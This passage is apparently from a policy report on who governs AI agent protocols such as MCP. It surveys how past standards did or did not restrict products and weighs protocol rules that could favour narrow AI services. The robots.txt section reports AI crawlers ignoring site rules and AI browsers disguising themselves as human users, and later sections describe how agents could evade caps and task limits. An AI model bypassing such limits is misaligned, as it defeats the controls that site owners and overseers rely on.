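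| Associate (non-profit, academic and government bodies) | Free | None | None |

The charter caps platinum membership at eight, and the same eight companies have filled it since the launch, so a group of hospitals couldn't buy a board seat of its own. It could pay for gold membership, but all gold members share one seat, which an executive from the online retail company Shopify holds, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *Governing Board* page. There were 18 gold members at the launch, and the foundation announced 18 more in February 2026. A small company with an excellent clause checker would pay $5,000 or $10,000 and have no seat.

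These rules are unusual even for the Linux Foundation. Bucknall and colleagues compare them with those of the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which hosts Kubernetes, a system for running software across many computers. It has no cap on platinum members. Silver members can have up to three seats on its board, and developers elect two more. It also has an advisory body reserved for organisations that use the software without selling it. A similar body for AI protocols could give a formal say to hospitals and banks, which are among the buyers most likely to want services they can check and replace.

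The founding companies also have a veto during a three-year start-up period. Any platinum member that has contributed a project can block changes to the charter, new rules, an increase in the cap and the admission of new projects. Bucknall and colleagues name Anthropic, Block and OpenAI as the companies with this veto. If supporters of narrow services designed their own protocol and offered it to the foundation before about the end of 2028, any of the three could keep it out.

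### Who can change MCP

The foundation's board doesn't decide what goes into MCP. Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* says the protocol's governance would stay the same after the move to the foundation.

Anyone can submit a formal proposal to the Model Context Protocol project (Model Context Protocol, 2025). Maintainers review proposals and decide which to sponsor. A small group of core maintainers then votes, and either of the two lead maintainers can veto the result. The lead maintainers also appoint and remove the core maintainers.

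Lead maintainers of the Model Context Protocol serve for life unless they step down, and contributors cannot remove them. One of the protocol's inventors has stepped down, and the Model Context Protocol (2026) project announced a new second lead maintainer in April 2026, along with a core maintainer from AWS. PyTorch, a widely used library for building AI models, also has a lifetime leader, but a large enough majority of its core maintainers can remove that person. At Kubernetes, active contributors elect a seven-member committee for two-year terms.

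Changing these rules would be difficult. Only the lead maintainers can propose an amendment, which then needs the support of two-thirds of the core maintainers and the approval of a Linux Foundation company. Bucknall and colleagues write that only two people can decide to make the project more accountable, which slightly overstates the lead maintainers' power, since they can't pass an amendment alone.

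The Model Context Protocol (MCP) project reserves no seats for companies. Its original governance proposal tied membership to individuals, partly to prevent any one organisation from capturing the project. But the lead and core maintainers all work for companies among the foundation's eight platinum members. Some also hold positions in the foundation: a lead maintainer chairs its technical committee, and OpenAI's Nick Cooper, a core maintainer, sits on both the committee and the board.

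Bucknall and colleagues warn that lead maintainers could favour their employers' models, block features that help competitors, or decline to add security measures that their employers dislike, though they don't accuse anyone of doing so. A rule that discouraged general agents would threaten those employers' products much more directly than most security measures do.

### What the companies and governments want

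Five of the eight platinum members have an interest in general agents. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI develop leading general models, and Microsoft and AWS sell access to such models through their cloud services. Each of the five has one seat on the nine-member board, so together they hold a majority. They also gain when tools become cheaper.

The other three have different businesses but don't seem to want fewer agents. Block contributed goose, a framework for building agents, and Cloudflare hosts many MCP servers. Bloomberg is perhaps the closest of the eight to a specialist supplier, since it sells financial data. But in the Agentic AI Foundation (2025) launch announcement, Bloomberg's chief technology officer looked forward to systems that "do far more than simple question-answering".

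The other companies' statements in that announcement are similar. Google wanted shared standards so that people would adopt the technology widely, OpenAI wanted agents to "reach their full potential", and Microsoft wanted to make "the agentic future" a reality. Press releases are naturally enthusiastic, but these companies also decide which projects the foundation accepts.

Members from cautious industries could in principle push for standards that exclude general agents. JPMorgan Chase and American Express are gold members, and Visa and Wells Fargo joined later. But the foundation's executive director, Mazin Gilbert, said in the Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Welcomes 57 New Members* that such companies need neutral infrastructure for "building agents at scale". Gilbert has a reason to describe members' motives this way, and a bank may privately care more about control than scale.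 However, a bank can get a lot of control by running general agents behind its own checks, so it doesn't necessarily need a standard that excludes them.

The US government is also trying to speed up the adoption of agents. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* gives the initiative's aims as ensuring that agents are "widely adopted with confidence" and "cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier". The initiative supports industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity.

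NIST argues that agents' usefulness depends on how well they can interact with outside systems and data, and that the market could fragment without interoperability. It wants better interoperability so that companies will use more agents. Supporters of combining narrow services also see poor interoperability as an obstacle, but they expect separate services to benefit most from removing it.

The NIST centre that launched the initiative was then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from NIST, NSA and CISA, shows that by October 2026 a centre at NIST was using the name Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. NIST has continued to work on how agents identify themselves. Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), published the same month,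 is the second post in a series on agents' identity, authentication and authorisation. Identity rules could help a company check which services it is dealing with, but they could equally help an agent log in to more systems without a person present.

China has gone further towards official standards. *China unveils national AI agent standards to accelerate interoperable AI ecosystem* (Li, 2026) reports that the country released seven national standards in June 2026. They cover how agents identify themselves, find each other, work together and call outside tools. Like MCP and A2A, which together cover roughly the same ground, the standards are for connecting agents.

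International bodies are at an earlier stage. Bucknall and colleagues report that the ITU has started developing standards specifically for AI agents. ISO's AI standards so far don't focus on agents, though many are relevant to them.

Neither the foundation nor NIST proposed a limit on how general or autonomous an agent may be in its launch announcement. Both organisations do work on safety in other ways. The Agentic AI Foundation says it has working groups on security and privacy, on traceability, and on "governance, risk and regulatory alignment". Someone could raise limits in one of these groups, and even silver members can propose a new group. But a working group can only develop a proposal, and the foundation's senior committees would still belong to the platinum members.

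### The case for concentrated control

A small group can keep a protocol coherent while it changes quickly. MCP's maintainers removed sessions from the whole protocol in a single revision, whereas OSI's delegates often settled disagreements by keeping every option. The formal system also makes MCP less dependent on one person. The lead maintainer who announced the April 2026 appointments wrote that the system was meant to stop any individual from becoming a bottleneck, and that it had worked well through two releases and the move to the foundation.

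Concentrated control might also make the protocol safer. If security requires changes that many developers find inconvenient, a few leaders can impose them without waiting for everyone to agree. Bucknall and colleagues accept that this could be beneficial or even necessary, despite their concerns about accountability.

The 2026 proposal that applications start only verified local servers shows the limits of this argument. Developers of existing servers would have had to publish a file describing what each one runs, and application makers to enforce the rule. The project instead kept its design and clarified its position in its security policy. MCP had belonged to the foundation for four months, but Bucknall and colleagues attribute the public response to Anthropic.

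Leaders with the power to impose a security measure declined to do so. That may have been reasonable, since the change would have broken existing servers. A more open process might well have reached the same result, because a democratic standards body can be even more reluctant to break its members' software than leaders who can decide alone. Thousands of server authors would have had a clear reason to object, while the users who stood to benefit might never have heard of the proposal.

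Defenders can also point out that unhappy developers are free to leave, since MCP's licence lets anyone copy the specification and develop a different version. Bucknall and colleagues doubt that such a version could compete, because MCP is so widespread and many companies that might pay for a rival already support the foundation. They also note that neither the foundation nor MCP has a set date for relaxing central control, apart from the three-year start-up period.

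Supporters of narrow services might even prefer concentrated control if they could persuade the people who held it. Two sympathetic lead maintainers could do more for them in a month than a few IETF participants could in years. The lead maintainers could appoint like-minded core maintainers and block changes that helped agents act without a person present. But they couldn't make anyone use the result. If a new version shut out general agents, OpenAI, Google and others could keep using the old version or copy it, and most toolmakers would probably follow their largest customers.

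### Whose votes a steering standard would need

Suppose supporters want MCP to require a person's approval before a tool changes anything. They could write the proposal, but they would need a maintainer to sponsor it, the core maintainers to pass it and both lead maintainers not to veto it. Everyone with a vote would work for a company that sells, hosts or uses agents. Some might still support the rule, especially after a serious accident, because their employers would suffer if customers stopped trusting agents.

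Developers of a separate protocol for narrow services could instead ask the foundation to host it. They would need approval from the board and from a technical committee made up entirely of platinum members' representatives, and Anthropic, Block or OpenAI could veto the proposal. These companies might accept a protocol that general agents could also use, but they would have little reason to accept one that excluded general agents. An agreement among competitors to exclude a type of product could also raise questions under competition law.

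Supporters of a standard that restricts agents would get a fairer hearing at the IETF, but because it works by rough consensus, they would still have to answer objections from engineers whose employers sell agents. At ISO or the ITU, they would have to persuade governments. The United States is promoting agents partly to stay ahead, and China has already published standards for connecting them, so both would probably oppose an international standard that restricted agents.

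Supporters can publish a protocol without anyone's vote and use it themselves, perhaps starting with a few hospitals. If that worked, they could ask MCP's maintainers for an optional extension that lets services publish their test results and limits in a common format. The maintainers might well agree, because general agents would benefit from it too.

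## Have standards ever limited what gets built?

Standards have kept a few products off the market, usually because a law or contract let someone block the sale. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes hard law, soft law such as voluntary standards, and the "power of the purse", which includes governments' purchasing requirements. Private licences and habit have also limited what companies make. How long each limit lasted, and how people got round it, depended heavily on its source.

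### When a voluntary body refuses

In 1999, some IETF engineers working on internet telephony asked whether their new standard should include wiretapping features. Telephone companies had long built such features, often because the law required it. The IETF's leaders opened a mailing list that close to 500 people joined, and held a debate at a full meeting in Washington, where 29 people spoke. Very few spoke strongly in favour and many spoke against, but a sizeable share of the audience abstained in the show of hands. A press report collected in ICIR's *Papers on the history of interactions* described four months of grim debate and thousands of messages.

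The IETF (2000) announced that it would not consider requirements for wiretapping when it wrote standards. It explained that laws differ between countries and that hidden access makes a protocol more complex and less secure, even when nobody uses it. The IETF took no moral position, partly because nobody can detect the morality of an act "on the wire". A protocol that tried to exclude general agents would have much the same difficulty detecting them.

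The policy still stands, but it limited only the IETF's own standards. The IETF suggested that bodies serving a single jurisdiction were better suited to the work, and it asked anyone who designed wiretapping features to publish them. Cisco, which makes network equipment, published its design, and the IETF distributed it as a vendor's document with a note pointing readers to the refusal. Baker (2005), in *New Rules On Internet Wiretapping Challenged*, dates that document to October 2004 and lists its three authors, including Fred Baker himself, who had chaired the IETF when it refused.

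The IETF had more effect with TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic. Older versions let a server use one long-lived secret key to set up all its connections. A bank could copy the key to its monitoring equipment to read recorded traffic, but anyone who stole the key could read that traffic too. According to Rapid7 (2016), the working group removed this method from the draft of TLS 1.3 in mid-2014. It kept only methods that provide forward secrecy, in which each connection uses fresh keys and a stolen server key doesn't unlock old recordings.

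On 22 September 2016, BITS, a group representing about 100 of the top 150 US financial companies, asked the working group to restore the old method. Kenny (2016), one of the participants, replied that the request came a bit late, because the working group had dropped the method about a dozen drafts earlier. BITS later backed an optional feature that would have let a third party decrypt traffic inside a data centre, but CyberScoop reported that it was failing to win support. The IETF published TLS 1.3 in August 2018 without the old method.

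Two months later, the European standards body ETSI published a variant called eTLS, which let the server keep reusing one key. ETSI (2018) described it as "created by industry, for industry" and argued that data centres needed it to detect attacks and meet legal duties. The IETF (2018) objected mainly to the TLS name. It agreed that ordinary TLS 1.3 clients could connect to eTLS servers without changes, so a bank that wanted the variant had to alter only its own equipment. ETSI (2019) defended the variant as necessary for its members and agreed to rename it Enterprise Transport Security.

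ETSI pointed out that the server's certificate would reveal the change to users, but the digital rights group EFF argued that the variant undermined security invisibly and called it "Extra Terrible Security".

So the IETF's refusal changed what most websites use by default, and delayed a determined minority by about two years, from their request to the ETSI variant. TLS 1.3 also made connections faster, which gave websites a reason to adopt it whatever they thought of the restriction. Banks could stay on the previous version, although *Deprecating Obsolete Key Exchange Methods in (D)TLS 1.2* (Aviram, 2025), a draft, would retire the same method there. In September 2025, NIST (2025) published a guide to monitoring TLS 1.3 traffic in ways that comply with the standard, so the excluded firms eventually got much of what they wanted.

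Makers of general agents would be in a better position than the banks were. They make up most of the market for agent protocols, and they already run a standards body, so they wouldn't need to find another.

### Requests that nobody has to obey

Do Not Track was a web browser setting that sent websites a message asking them not to follow the user around the web. LWN, a technology news site, reports that Microsoft and Apple added it to their browsers in early 2011 and Google in November 2012. A W3C working group formed in September 2011 to define what websites should do when they received the message.

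Advertisers had little reason to agree. Microsoft turned the setting on by default in 2012, so advertisers could argue that the message no longer showed what the user had chosen. Their trade group, the Digital Advertising Alliance, left the talks in 2013. Consumer Watchdog's *Web Standards Group Plans To Continue Do-Not-Track Effort* reports that W3C's chief executive promised to continue "with renewed momentum". By 2018, all the major browsers could send the message, according to W3C's *Do Not Track and the GDPR* (2018). But few websites acted on it, and W3C's group closed in January 2019. Its final document, *Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)*, cites insufficient deployment as the reason.

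Do Not Track therefore limited almost nothing in eight years. It may have helped trackers slightly, because they can identify a user by the combination of settings in their browser. The University of Oxford's *Do Not Track* (2020) explains this risk and notes that Apple removed the feature from Safari a month after the group closed.

Global Privacy Control, a browser signal based on nearly the same technical idea, did better once it had legal backing. California requires many companies to honour it, and in 2022 the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle claims that it had, among other things, ignored the signal.

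Robots.txt, an older request, is a text file listing the pages a website wants automated visitors to leave alone. Search engines mostly obeyed it for decades because they needed websites' goodwill, but AI companies have been less consistent. TollBit, a company that monitors bots and helps publishers charge for access, has published several measurements of compliance.

| Period | What TollBit measured | Result |
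|---|---|---|
| Last quarter of 2024 | Share of AI bots' requests that ignored robots.txt | 3.3% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | The same | 13.26% |
| Last quarter of 2025 | The same | 30% |
| First half of 2026 | Share of identified AI page fetchers in Europe that reached forbidden pages | About 15% |

The figures for 2024 and mid-2025 come from TollBit's *State of the Bots* (2025), the 30% from Digiday, and the latest from PPC Land's *15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached disallowed URLs, TollBit finds* (2026). They don't form a clean trend, because the last row covers one continent and counts bots instead of requests, and a WIRED report put the share for late 2025 at only about 13%. TollBit also benefits commercially when publishers worry about bots. Still, the 2025 figures are all well above the 3.3% of late 2024.

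Part of the disagreement is over whether robots.txt applies to page fetchers, which load a page because a person has just asked a chatbot something. OpenAI states in its documentation that robots.txt may not apply to its fetcher because a user prompts the request, and Google takes a similar position on its own fetcher. Anthropic says all three of its bots respect the file. TollBit counts every visit to a forbidden page as a violation, regardless of the company's stated policy.

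The argument for exempting fetchers would work just as well for general agents. If a protocol had only a voluntary rule that agents keep away from services meant for people and fixed programs, an agent's maker could argue that it didn't apply because a person had requested the task.

Websites are now blocking bots instead of asking them to stay away. Since 15 September 2026, Cloudflare has by default blocked AI training crawlers and agents on pages with advertisements for domains new to its service. More than 20% of web domains use Cloudflare, so this matters more than any text file. But websites can block only the bots they can identify. TollBit warned in 2025 that AI browsers such as Perplexity's Comet look exactly like a person using Chrome, and that outside firms rent out browsers that can solve the puzzles meant to keep bots away.

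### The DVD licence

Film studios encrypt DVDs, so a company needs secret keys to build a player. To get the keys legally, it has to sign the DVD Copy Control Association's licence, which restricts what the player may do. A company that broke the terms could end up in court, so the association had a way to enforce its rules that neither W3C nor the IETF had.

Kaleidescape, a Californian company, signed the licence and sold expensive home servers that copied customers' DVDs onto hard drives, so a family could watch its films without finding the discs. The association sued in 2004. Kaleidescape won in 2007, when a judge decided that the disputed rule wasn't part of the contract, but an appeals court reversed that decision in 2009. A judge banned sales in 2012, and a higher court suspended the ban. The two sides settled in 2014, and Kaleidescape agreed to stop selling the servers by the end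 of November.

The contract took a popular product off the market after about ten years, but it mainly restrained the reputable companies that signed it. It did much less to stop people from copying DVDs, because programmers had broken the encryption in 1999 and anyone willing to ignore the law could make copies with free software.

MCP has no equivalent of the DVD keys. Its specification and code are free, so nobody can make access to them conditional on good behaviour. The companies that own leading AI models can set such conditions by forbidding certain uses in their terms of service and cutting off customers who break those terms, but most of these companies sell general agents themselves.

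### When the law adopts a standard

In 1905, a boiler explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts killed 58 people. Massachusetts soon wrote detailed rules for boilers, and the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published a national code that other states could copy. The code allowed the lap seam, an overlapping joint that tended to crack unseen, only in small boilers at low pressure. Makers of larger boilers had to use a stronger joint.

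ASME's boiler code is a clear case of a standard that limited what companies built, and it has lasted for more than a century. States gave the code legal force, and at least 45 had adopted it by the early 1980s. It is also easy to enforce because boilers are large and rarely move, and an inspector can look for the maker's stamp and measure the plates. Insurers wanted the inspections too. The main ways around the code were its own exceptions, such as looser rules for boilers already in use.

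However, the boiler industry didn't shrink. It went on to build larger boilers that ran at much higher pressures, and customers' greater confidence in them probably helped. The code limited how companies made boilers but not how powerful a boiler could be.

The European Union's rules on chargers allow an unusually good comparison between a voluntary standard and a mandatory one, because the EU tried a voluntary agreement first. In 2009, the main phone makers promised to support a common charger based on the micro-USB connector. Apple signed, offered an adapter, and kept its own connector. In 2022, the EU passed a law requiring a USB-C port on phones and many other small devices sold there from 28 December 2024, and on laptops from 28 April 2026. Apple put USB-C on the iPhone worldwide in September 2023, more than a year before the phone deadline.

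Apple might have switched its phones to USB-C anyway, since it had already moved most of its tablets and laptops. But it had kept its own phone connector through more than a decade of nonbinding requests to change. Officials can check compliance by looking at the phone's port, and a company that wants European customers has to sell where the law applies. A company can still avoid the requirement by making a device that charges only wirelessly.

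### When the government is the customer

A large buyer can set rules without banning anything. Since 2019, US law has required new major weapon programmes to use, as far as practicable, modular designs with open interfaces, so that the armed forces can replace a radar or a computer without going back to the original supplier. Supporters of composition want something similar for AI.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, reported in 2025 that most of the weapon programmes it reviewed had used the approach to some extent, while others cited the extra cost and time as barriers. Most had also failed to plan for it fully. As with GOSIP, an official requirement allowed programmes to carry on much as before. The military is almost the only customer for these weapons, so it is hard to imagine a buyer with more influence, but its own staff decide what counts as practicable.

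A fully modular fighter jet is still a fighter jet. The armed forces want modular weapons because they expect them to be cheaper to improve, so if modularity worked as intended, the weapons would become more capable over time. A government that bought only modular AI could likewise end up with a general agent whose parts are easy to replace.

### What MIDI left out

Sometimes a standard limits a field because of what its designers didn't think to include. MIDI, which electronic instrument makers introduced in 1983, lets a keyboard control a synthesiser from another company. It describes music roughly as a keyboard player produces it, by pressing one of 128 numbered keys with a certain force and later releasing it.

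This suits pianos much better than violins or voices, which slide between notes and change each note while it sounds. MIDI has a message for bending pitch, but it bends every note on the same channel, so a musician playing a chord on one channel can't raise only the top note. Tunings that don't divide the octave into twelve steps are also awkward.

Musicians found ways round this from the start, for example by giving each string of a guitar its own channel. Manufacturers agreed on a common version of this method in 2018, which allows independent expression on up to 15 notes at once, and announced MIDI 2.0 in 2020. The limit still made some kinds of music inconvenient for more than 30 years. It probably had more influence on what people built than Do Not Track did, though nobody intended it to.

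MIDI shaped its field without any law, which might give supporters of narrow services some encouragement. But its limits lasted because most customers were happy with keyboards. If a protocol for AI tools left something out and made general agents inconvenient, some of its largest users would be frustrated and would fix it in the next version.

### Steel producers and plastic tubes

The case that most resembles a plan to exclude general agents involves the tubes that carry electrical wires through walls. In the late 1970s, most American builders used steel tubes. Carlon, a company owned by Indian Head, had developed a competing tube made of flexible plastic.

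To sell the tube widely, Carlon needed it included in the National Electrical Code. The National Fire Protection Association, a private body whose members include manufacturers, firefighters, insurers and officials, revises this code every three years. Many governments adopt it as law. Allied Tube & Conduit, the largest US producer of steel tubes, later told the Supreme Court that 26 states had adopted the code word for word and another 19 with amendments. Testing laboratories, insurers and electricians also relied on it, so a product outside the code was hard to sell even where no law required compliance.

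Carlon applied in 1978. An expert panel at first rejected the tube but approved it in December 1979. The proposal then needed a simple majority at the association's annual meeting in May 1980, where anyone who had been a member for 30 days could vote.

Allied and other steel companies recruited people to attend the meeting and vote with them. According to the *Brief of the United States and the Federal Trade Commission Amicus Curiae*, Allied paid the dues and expenses of 155 people. Allied's lawyer acknowledged at the Supreme Court hearing in *Allied Tube & Conduit Corporation v. Indian Head, Inc* (1988) that the recruits included sales agents and the wife of a sales director. The steel companies had 230 votes in total, and CaseBriefsCo's *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc* puts their spending at over $100,000, or roughly $435 a vote.

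The meeting rejected the plastic tube by 394 votes to 390. Without the 230 recruits, it would have approved the tube by 390 to 164.

Carlon appealed to the association's board, which decided that the steel companies had circumvented the rules but not broken them. In October 1981, Carlon sued under the Sherman Act, the main US competition law. A jury found that packing the meeting had "subverted" the association's process and unreasonably restrained trade. It awarded $3.8 million, which the law triples to $11.4 million.

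The trial judge threw out the verdict. An earlier Supreme Court decision, Noerr, protects people who lobby the government, even for a law that hurts their competitors. In that case, railways had run a deceptive publicity campaign against the trucking industry, and the Court held that the Sherman Act didn't apply. The judge thought the association was much like a legislature, so packing its meeting was a kind of lobbying. An appeals court disagreed, and the Supreme Court took the case.

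In *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against Allied by seven votes to two. The association was a private body with no official authority, and some of its members had a financial interest in restraining competition. The Court therefore did not treat it as a legislature, even though legislatures routinely copied its code. Allied was liable even though it had followed the association's rules, because the Court reasoned that private standards can benefit competition only if safeguards stop interested members from biasing them. The protection for lobbying didn't cover the harm that the exclusion caused in the marketplace apart from any law that adopted the code.

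Allied had a serious point about safety. The plastic could burn and give off toxic fumes, and Allied's lawyer told the Court that both lower courts had accepted there was scientific evidence of the danger. The association allowed the tube in 1984, but only in buildings of up to three storeys. The steel companies had kept it out of the code entirely for about three years and out of taller buildings for longer, and their lawyer argued that the delay had given everyone time to consider the hazard. The Court still refused to let the companies decide the question by buying votes.

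### What this means for AI companies

If the eight companies with the most power in the Agentic AI Foundation agreed to keep general agents off MCP, a start-up whose agent lost access could sue them for three times its losses. The foundation might also be liable. In 1982, the Supreme Court held ASME, a standards body, liable after members of one of its committees used an official-looking letter to suggest that a competitor's boiler safety device was dangerous.

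The companies would argue that general agents are dangerous. That might help them, because US courts usually weigh a standard's benefits against its harm to competition. The Justice Department and FTC wrote in the Allied Tube case that members who present accurate technical information about a rival product's safety generally don't break the law. It's riskier to argue that competition itself is unsafe. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected that defence from a society of engineers, which had banned competitive bidding on the grounds that low prices would lead to dangerous buildings. A rule that any system with access to payments must pass a published security test looks easier to defend as technical evidence than an agreement that nobody will sell agents, which looks more like the engineers' ban.

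Much would also depend on whose agents the rule excluded. If it shut out newcomers but exempted the founders' own products, the founders would closely resemble the steel companies. If the founders gave up their own agents too, their motive would seem better, but customers might complain that competitors had agreed to withhold a product. Makers of narrow services could get into the same trouble if they packed a working group to keep agents out.

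A standards group can lower its legal risk by letting anyone take part, publishing its tests and reasons, offering a fair appeal, and leaving companies free to sell products that don't comply. The European Commission's guidelines similarly treat open, transparent, voluntary standards as normally harmless to competition. A single company can also usually decide by itself not to sell agents. But each of these precautions makes the limit easier to avoid. A voluntary standard carries less legal risk largely because companies are free to ignore it, which also means it can't stop anyone from building an agent.

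The companies could instead ask a legislature to restrict general agents. In the United States, the Noerr doctrine would generally protect that request even if they made it together and for selfish reasons, and a resulting law would bind companies that had never joined the foundation. Lobbying may therefore carry less legal risk than using a protocol, though some people prefer protocols because they avoid politics.

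### The conditions general agents would have to meet

Four conditions seem to matter most in these cases: whether the limit has legal force, whether there is a gate that people can't easily bypass, whether an inspector can recognise the product, and whether companies have few other places to go. The ratings below are judgements, and some could reasonably be a step higher or lower.

| Case | Legal force | Firm gate | Recognisable product | Few alternatives | Effect on what companies built |
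|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiretapping refusal | No | No | Partly | No | Slight |
| TLS 1.3 | No | No | Partly | No | Changed the default; banks got a variant |
| Do Not Track | No | No | No | No | Almost none |
| Robots.txt | Rarely | No | Partly | No | Once considerable, now weakening |
| DVD licence | Yes, by contract | Partly | Yes | Yes | Ended one product after ten years |
| Boiler code | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Strong for over a century |
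| USB-C | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Strong since 2024 |
| Modular weapons | Yes, with exceptions | Partly | Partly | Yes | Uneven |
| MIDI | No | No | Yes | Partly | Moderate for over 30 years |
| Plastic tubes | In many places | Yes | Yes | Yes | Full exclusion for about three years |
| General agents in 2026 | No | No | Rarely | No | |

General agents do badly on all four. No law or contract requires companies to keep them off the main protocols, and both the agents and their makers could often manage without MCP.

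Recognition may be the hardest condition to fix. A boiler inspector can measure a seam, but the loop of code that turns bounded services into an agent may exist only on the customer's computer. A law could give a standard legal force, but its drafters would still have to decide what inspectors should look for.

The conditions are easier to meet inside one organisation. A hospital can block any service it has not approved, and contracts would make its requirements legally binding on suppliers. That would limit what the hospital uses, and perhaps what its suppliers build for it, but would have little effect on the rest of the industry.

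Even the successful standards limited fairly modest things. The boiler code and the USB-C law changed a joint and a socket, and companies kept selling boilers and phones. The limits on the plastic tube and the DVD server came closer to ruling out a whole kind of product, but steel tubes and ordinary DVD players were ready substitutes. Nobody in these cases used a standard to stop an industry from making its most promising product.

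These cases aren't a random sample, so they can't show how often standards succeed. Most are famous because people fought over them, and a standard that discouraged an invention without a public fight might leave no lawsuit or mailing-list argument to find. The four conditions also come from the cases they are supposed to explain. A fairer test would take every standard that one body adopted over several decades, rate each on the four conditions before looking at the outcomes, and then check which products disappeared.

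## What a protocol that favoured narrow services would have to contain

A protocol that favoured narrow services would need rules that are easy for such services to follow but hard for general agents. It could limit what a caller may ask for, how long a service may work, where it may send work and what it may store. It could also require a person to decide at certain points, and admit only services that a tester has approved. MCP or A2A could carry most of these rules as extra data in their messages, but enforcing them would be much harder.

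### Six possible rules

The protocol could accept only typed tasks, meaning tasks with a declared form of input and output. A translation task would take a text and two languages and return a text. "Renew this contract on good terms" would match no type, so nobody could send it. MCP tools already declare their inputs, so an extension would mainly have to add shared types for competing services. According to Kang and Diponegoro, A2A extensions can add new data and requirements, so A2A could carry types too. But people use A2A to delegate open-ended tasks, and requiring typed tasks would remove much of the reason to use it. Users would also have to wait for a committee to describe a service before they could use it. Callers could still get around the limit by putting a different request into any field that accepts free text.

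A cap of, say, 60 seconds and 50 cents per task would stop a service from turning a small job into a long project. It would also exclude useful slow work, such as an overnight simulation of a molecule, unless each type of task had its own cap. Either protocol could carry these limits. But a general agent that makes 200 calls could spend $100 without exceeding the cap on any call. The cap would have to cover the whole job, and even then an agent could open a new job when the money ran out. A limit on spending is easier to enforce than one on computing, because a payment company can refuse to pay more than the user authorised, while a caller can time an answer but can't see how many computers worked on it.

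A ban on passing work to another service without the caller's permission would make it harder for chains of services to grow unnoticed. It would also keep a confidential contract away from companies that the customer has never heard of. European data protection law similarly requires a company that processes personal data for a customer to get authorisation before it brings in a subcontractor. The burden would depend on what counts as delegation. Many small AI companies rent their models, so if a call to a rented model counts, they would need permission for almost every task. Having the customer approve a list of subcontractors once would be less work. A2A has an official extension, Traceability, that gives related messages a common identifier, and permissions could build on it. But a service could still contact another one outside the protocol.

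A service that keeps no memory between tasks can't carry a plan from one to the next. MCP's maintainers made it easier to run services this way when they removed sessions in July 2026, although a server can still store anything. An extension could let providers promise to delete everything after each task, and an auditor could test the promise by sending an invented word in one task and checking whether it appears in a later one. This would be less convenient for users. A firm that wants its own legal vocabulary in every translation, for example, would have to send a glossary each time. The caller would then keep the memory, which a general agent can do as easily as a firm can.

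Requiring human decisions would probably slow agents the most. The protocol could specify which actions need one, such as signing, paying, and writing to someone outside the firm. If 5 of an agent's 200 calls need approval and each approval takes 15 seconds, the total delay is 75 seconds, compared with 50 minutes for approving every call. MCP or A2A could include such a rule, but the approval would need a digital signature for that exact action, because a server can't detect who clicked a button. European banks do something similar when they link a customer's approval of an online payment to the amount and the recipient. Someone could still approve without reading, or give an agent control of the signing device.

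Certification would let a tester decide which services may register as translators or clause checkers. This would stop a general agent from registering as a translator and then offering to do anything. ERC-8004, the proposed Ethereum registry, already has a place for independent testers' findings, and an extension to MCP or A2A could copy it. Amazon's commercial registry of agents has access controls and audit logs but doesn't verify what an agent can do, as Kang and Diponegoro note. The main cost of certification is repeated testing, because AI products change often. This would hurt small specialists most, because they have fewer customers to share the cost. If a test costs $20,000 and a maker updates its service six times a year, certification adds $1,200 a year per customer for a maker with 100 customers, but only $12 for one with 10,000.

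Most of these rules apply to services, but the agent is often the caller. The firm with the purchasing agent could run the planner, memory and loop on its own computer and send each outside service a typed request within the cap. So the protocol would also need rules for callers, but a service usually can't tell whether a request comes from a chemist, a fixed program or an agent.

### A general model behind a narrow interface

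Even perfect rules about messages wouldn't determine what kind of system produces the answers. Drexler recommends describing AI systems by the services they provide, and only then asking how to build them. Programmers have long worked this way, because a program that depends only on a service's inputs and outputs keeps working when someone rebuilds the service. But customers then needn't know how the service works, which is a problem for a protocol meant to favour narrow AI, because a general agent could be providing the service.

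Suppose a start-up offers a certified translation service that takes German text, returns English text within 60 seconds and stores nothing. The start-up sends the text to a frontier model, one of the most capable general models available, and instructs it to translate. The customer has approved the model's developer as a subcontractor. The service follows all six rules, and it might well translate better than a model trained only for translation.

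Drexler would probably see little wrong with this, since translation is his own example of a narrow task that benefits from broad knowledge. He also argued in 2019 that restricting a component's resources and information limits what it can do, even if nobody understands how it works. A frontier model that can only return a page of English could still mistranslate the page, but it has few other ways to affect the world.

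Someone who wants less money to go into general models would be less satisfied. If a firm moves $100 of spending from a frontier developer's agent to the translation service, and the start-up pays $40 of it to the same developer for the model, the developer loses only $60, though market statistics would show the full $100 moving to narrow services.

Stricter checks could tell buyers more about the model.

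| Check | What buyers would learn | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of the service | How well it translates, and whether it will do other tasks | Which model does the work |
| An audit of the maker | Which model the maker was using that day | A change of model the next morning |
| Attestation of each answer | Which model produced the answer | How general that model is |
| Registration of models | How much computing went into a model, and its test results | Models that nobody registered |

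Attestation is technical proof of which program ran. ERC-8004 allows three methods: secure hardware can certify which program it runs, a cryptographic proof can show that a particular model produced an answer, or other computers can repeat the work, with their owners' deposits at stake. Developers who rent out frontier models would have to help supply the proof, but they have little reason to help buyers avoid those models.

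Attestation and registration would be most useful together. A buyer could look up the model that produced an answer and reject any model trained with more than a set amount of computing. In *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre proposes that developers eventually attach a cryptographically attested computing total to every output. A protocol could easily carry that total.

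However, computing power is a poor measure of generality. A weather model could use a lot of it and still forecast only the weather, while a small language model can discuss almost anything. Testing each registered model on a wide range of tasks would measure generality better. But a rule against general models that relied on those tests would penalise translation models for the broad knowledge that makes them good.

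### The case for legal force

The checks on frontier models depend on the companies that sell those models. A voluntary protocol can't make these companies cooperate, but a law could. A law could also create some of the conditions that helped earlier limits on products last, such as a gate that companies can't easily bypass.

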